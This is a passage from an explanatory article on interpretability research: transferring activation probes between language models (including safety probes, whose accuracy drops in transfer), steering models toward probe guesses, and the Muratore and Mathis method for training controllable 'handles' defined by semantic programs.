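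The transfer failed in the other direction. Probes moved into the 1-billion-parameter model performed close to chance, and even a probe trained on that model reached only 68.2. Transfer tended to be worse for models that were bad at the task, but ability wasn't the only factor. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 52.4 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A probe trained on that model reached about 78.5, so the model contained information that the transferred probes failed to detect.

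Safety probes lost more performance in transfer than probes for general knowledge. For probes detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts, average AUROC fell from 94.9 to 86.4 after transfer, even with the source model chosen by a preliminary test. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many unsafe answers a probe catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, which is closer to how a company would use a probe.

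The method also seems to help with ordinary updates. After two Qwen models were fine-tuned and quantized, anchor-based probes kept more of their performance than standard ones. But an engineer can't tell from the angles alone whether a transfer has worked, and predicting failures is still an open problem. Anchors can reduce the number of labelled examples needed to build a new probe, but the engineer still needs some from the new model to check it.

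### When steering helps and when it harms

A control is harder to build than a reading, because information that a probe can find in an activation may have little influence on the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on the word pairs. They changed the activation only when their probe and the model disagreed about the answer, using a vector half as long as the activation to push it away from the model's answer and towards the probe's.

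Steering the model towards a probe's guesses raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% on a late checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B. On a much earlier checkpoint, it lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. The early probe was often wrong, and steering towards its guesses changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

At the early checkpoint, steering toward the correct answers repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering toward the probe's guesses repaired 56 and a random direction of the same length repaired 12. At the final checkpoint, the correct answers repaired 241 of 271 errors and the probe's guesses repaired 174. The activation was therefore a good place to intervene even early in training, but a deployed system has no list of correct answers to steer by. If the probe becomes less accurate after an update, the control that depends on it will probably get worse too.

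These tests measured only one task, so they don't show whether steering harmed the model's other abilities. An engineer would also have to test a steering vector on many kinds of prompt. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that steering vectors are unreliable from one prompt to another. It also cites evidence that the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it.

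### Defining a control by its effects

Muratore and Mathis propose that the engineer first write down what a control should do, then train a handle in the network to do it. The handle is a small set of directions in the activations, like those that distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for. DAS needs a complete algorithm for the task, while the new method needs only a short "semantic program" that lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how a swap should change them.

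For example, a prompt has a question about the colour of coconuts and four options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list of answers is X, C, P, A. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, dividing by their total of 0.85 gives a reading of about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). After a swap, the first prompt's reading should become the second prompt's. If the model gives the fourth option the highest probability on the second prompt, it should now answer A to the coconut question. Training adjusts the handle until swaps have this effect. Every target comes from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

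To use the handle without a second prompt, the researchers train a controller along with it:

edit = G × (requested log-odds − current log-odds)

Log-odds put the reading on a scale suited to addition, and the matrix G converts the difference into a change along the handle's directions. An ordinary steering vector usually has a fixed strength, but this edit shrinks to zero when the model already gives the requested reading. A cap keeps the edit's size within the range produced by swaps between real prompts.

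On new multiple-choice prompts, Gemma 2 2B gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% with a handle from DAS and 34.2% with random directions. An engineer could also request a mixture, such as an even split between two answers, and the model came fairly close. The second test concerned whether an addition requires carrying a one. The controller succeeded on 63.7% of those requests, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers.

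A handle can also fail on inputs that look only slightly different. Muratore and Mathis trained handles for the position of the correct option, then changed the options' labels. Swaps worked every time with lowercase letters. When the receiving prompt used digits as labels, swaps worked on fewer than half of the pairs, even though the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model evidently doesn't depend on the handle alone when the labels are digits.

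The programs in these experiments were easy to write because each task had a short list of answers. A requirement like "the summary mentions every deadline" has no such list, for the same reason that it was hard to define for a proof. A handle that passes the swap test could still be a parasite, as the carry variable in Llama probably was. Muratore and Mathis tested the controller on only one model, whose weights stayed fixed. A team that fine-tuned its own model would have to check the handle again before relying on it.
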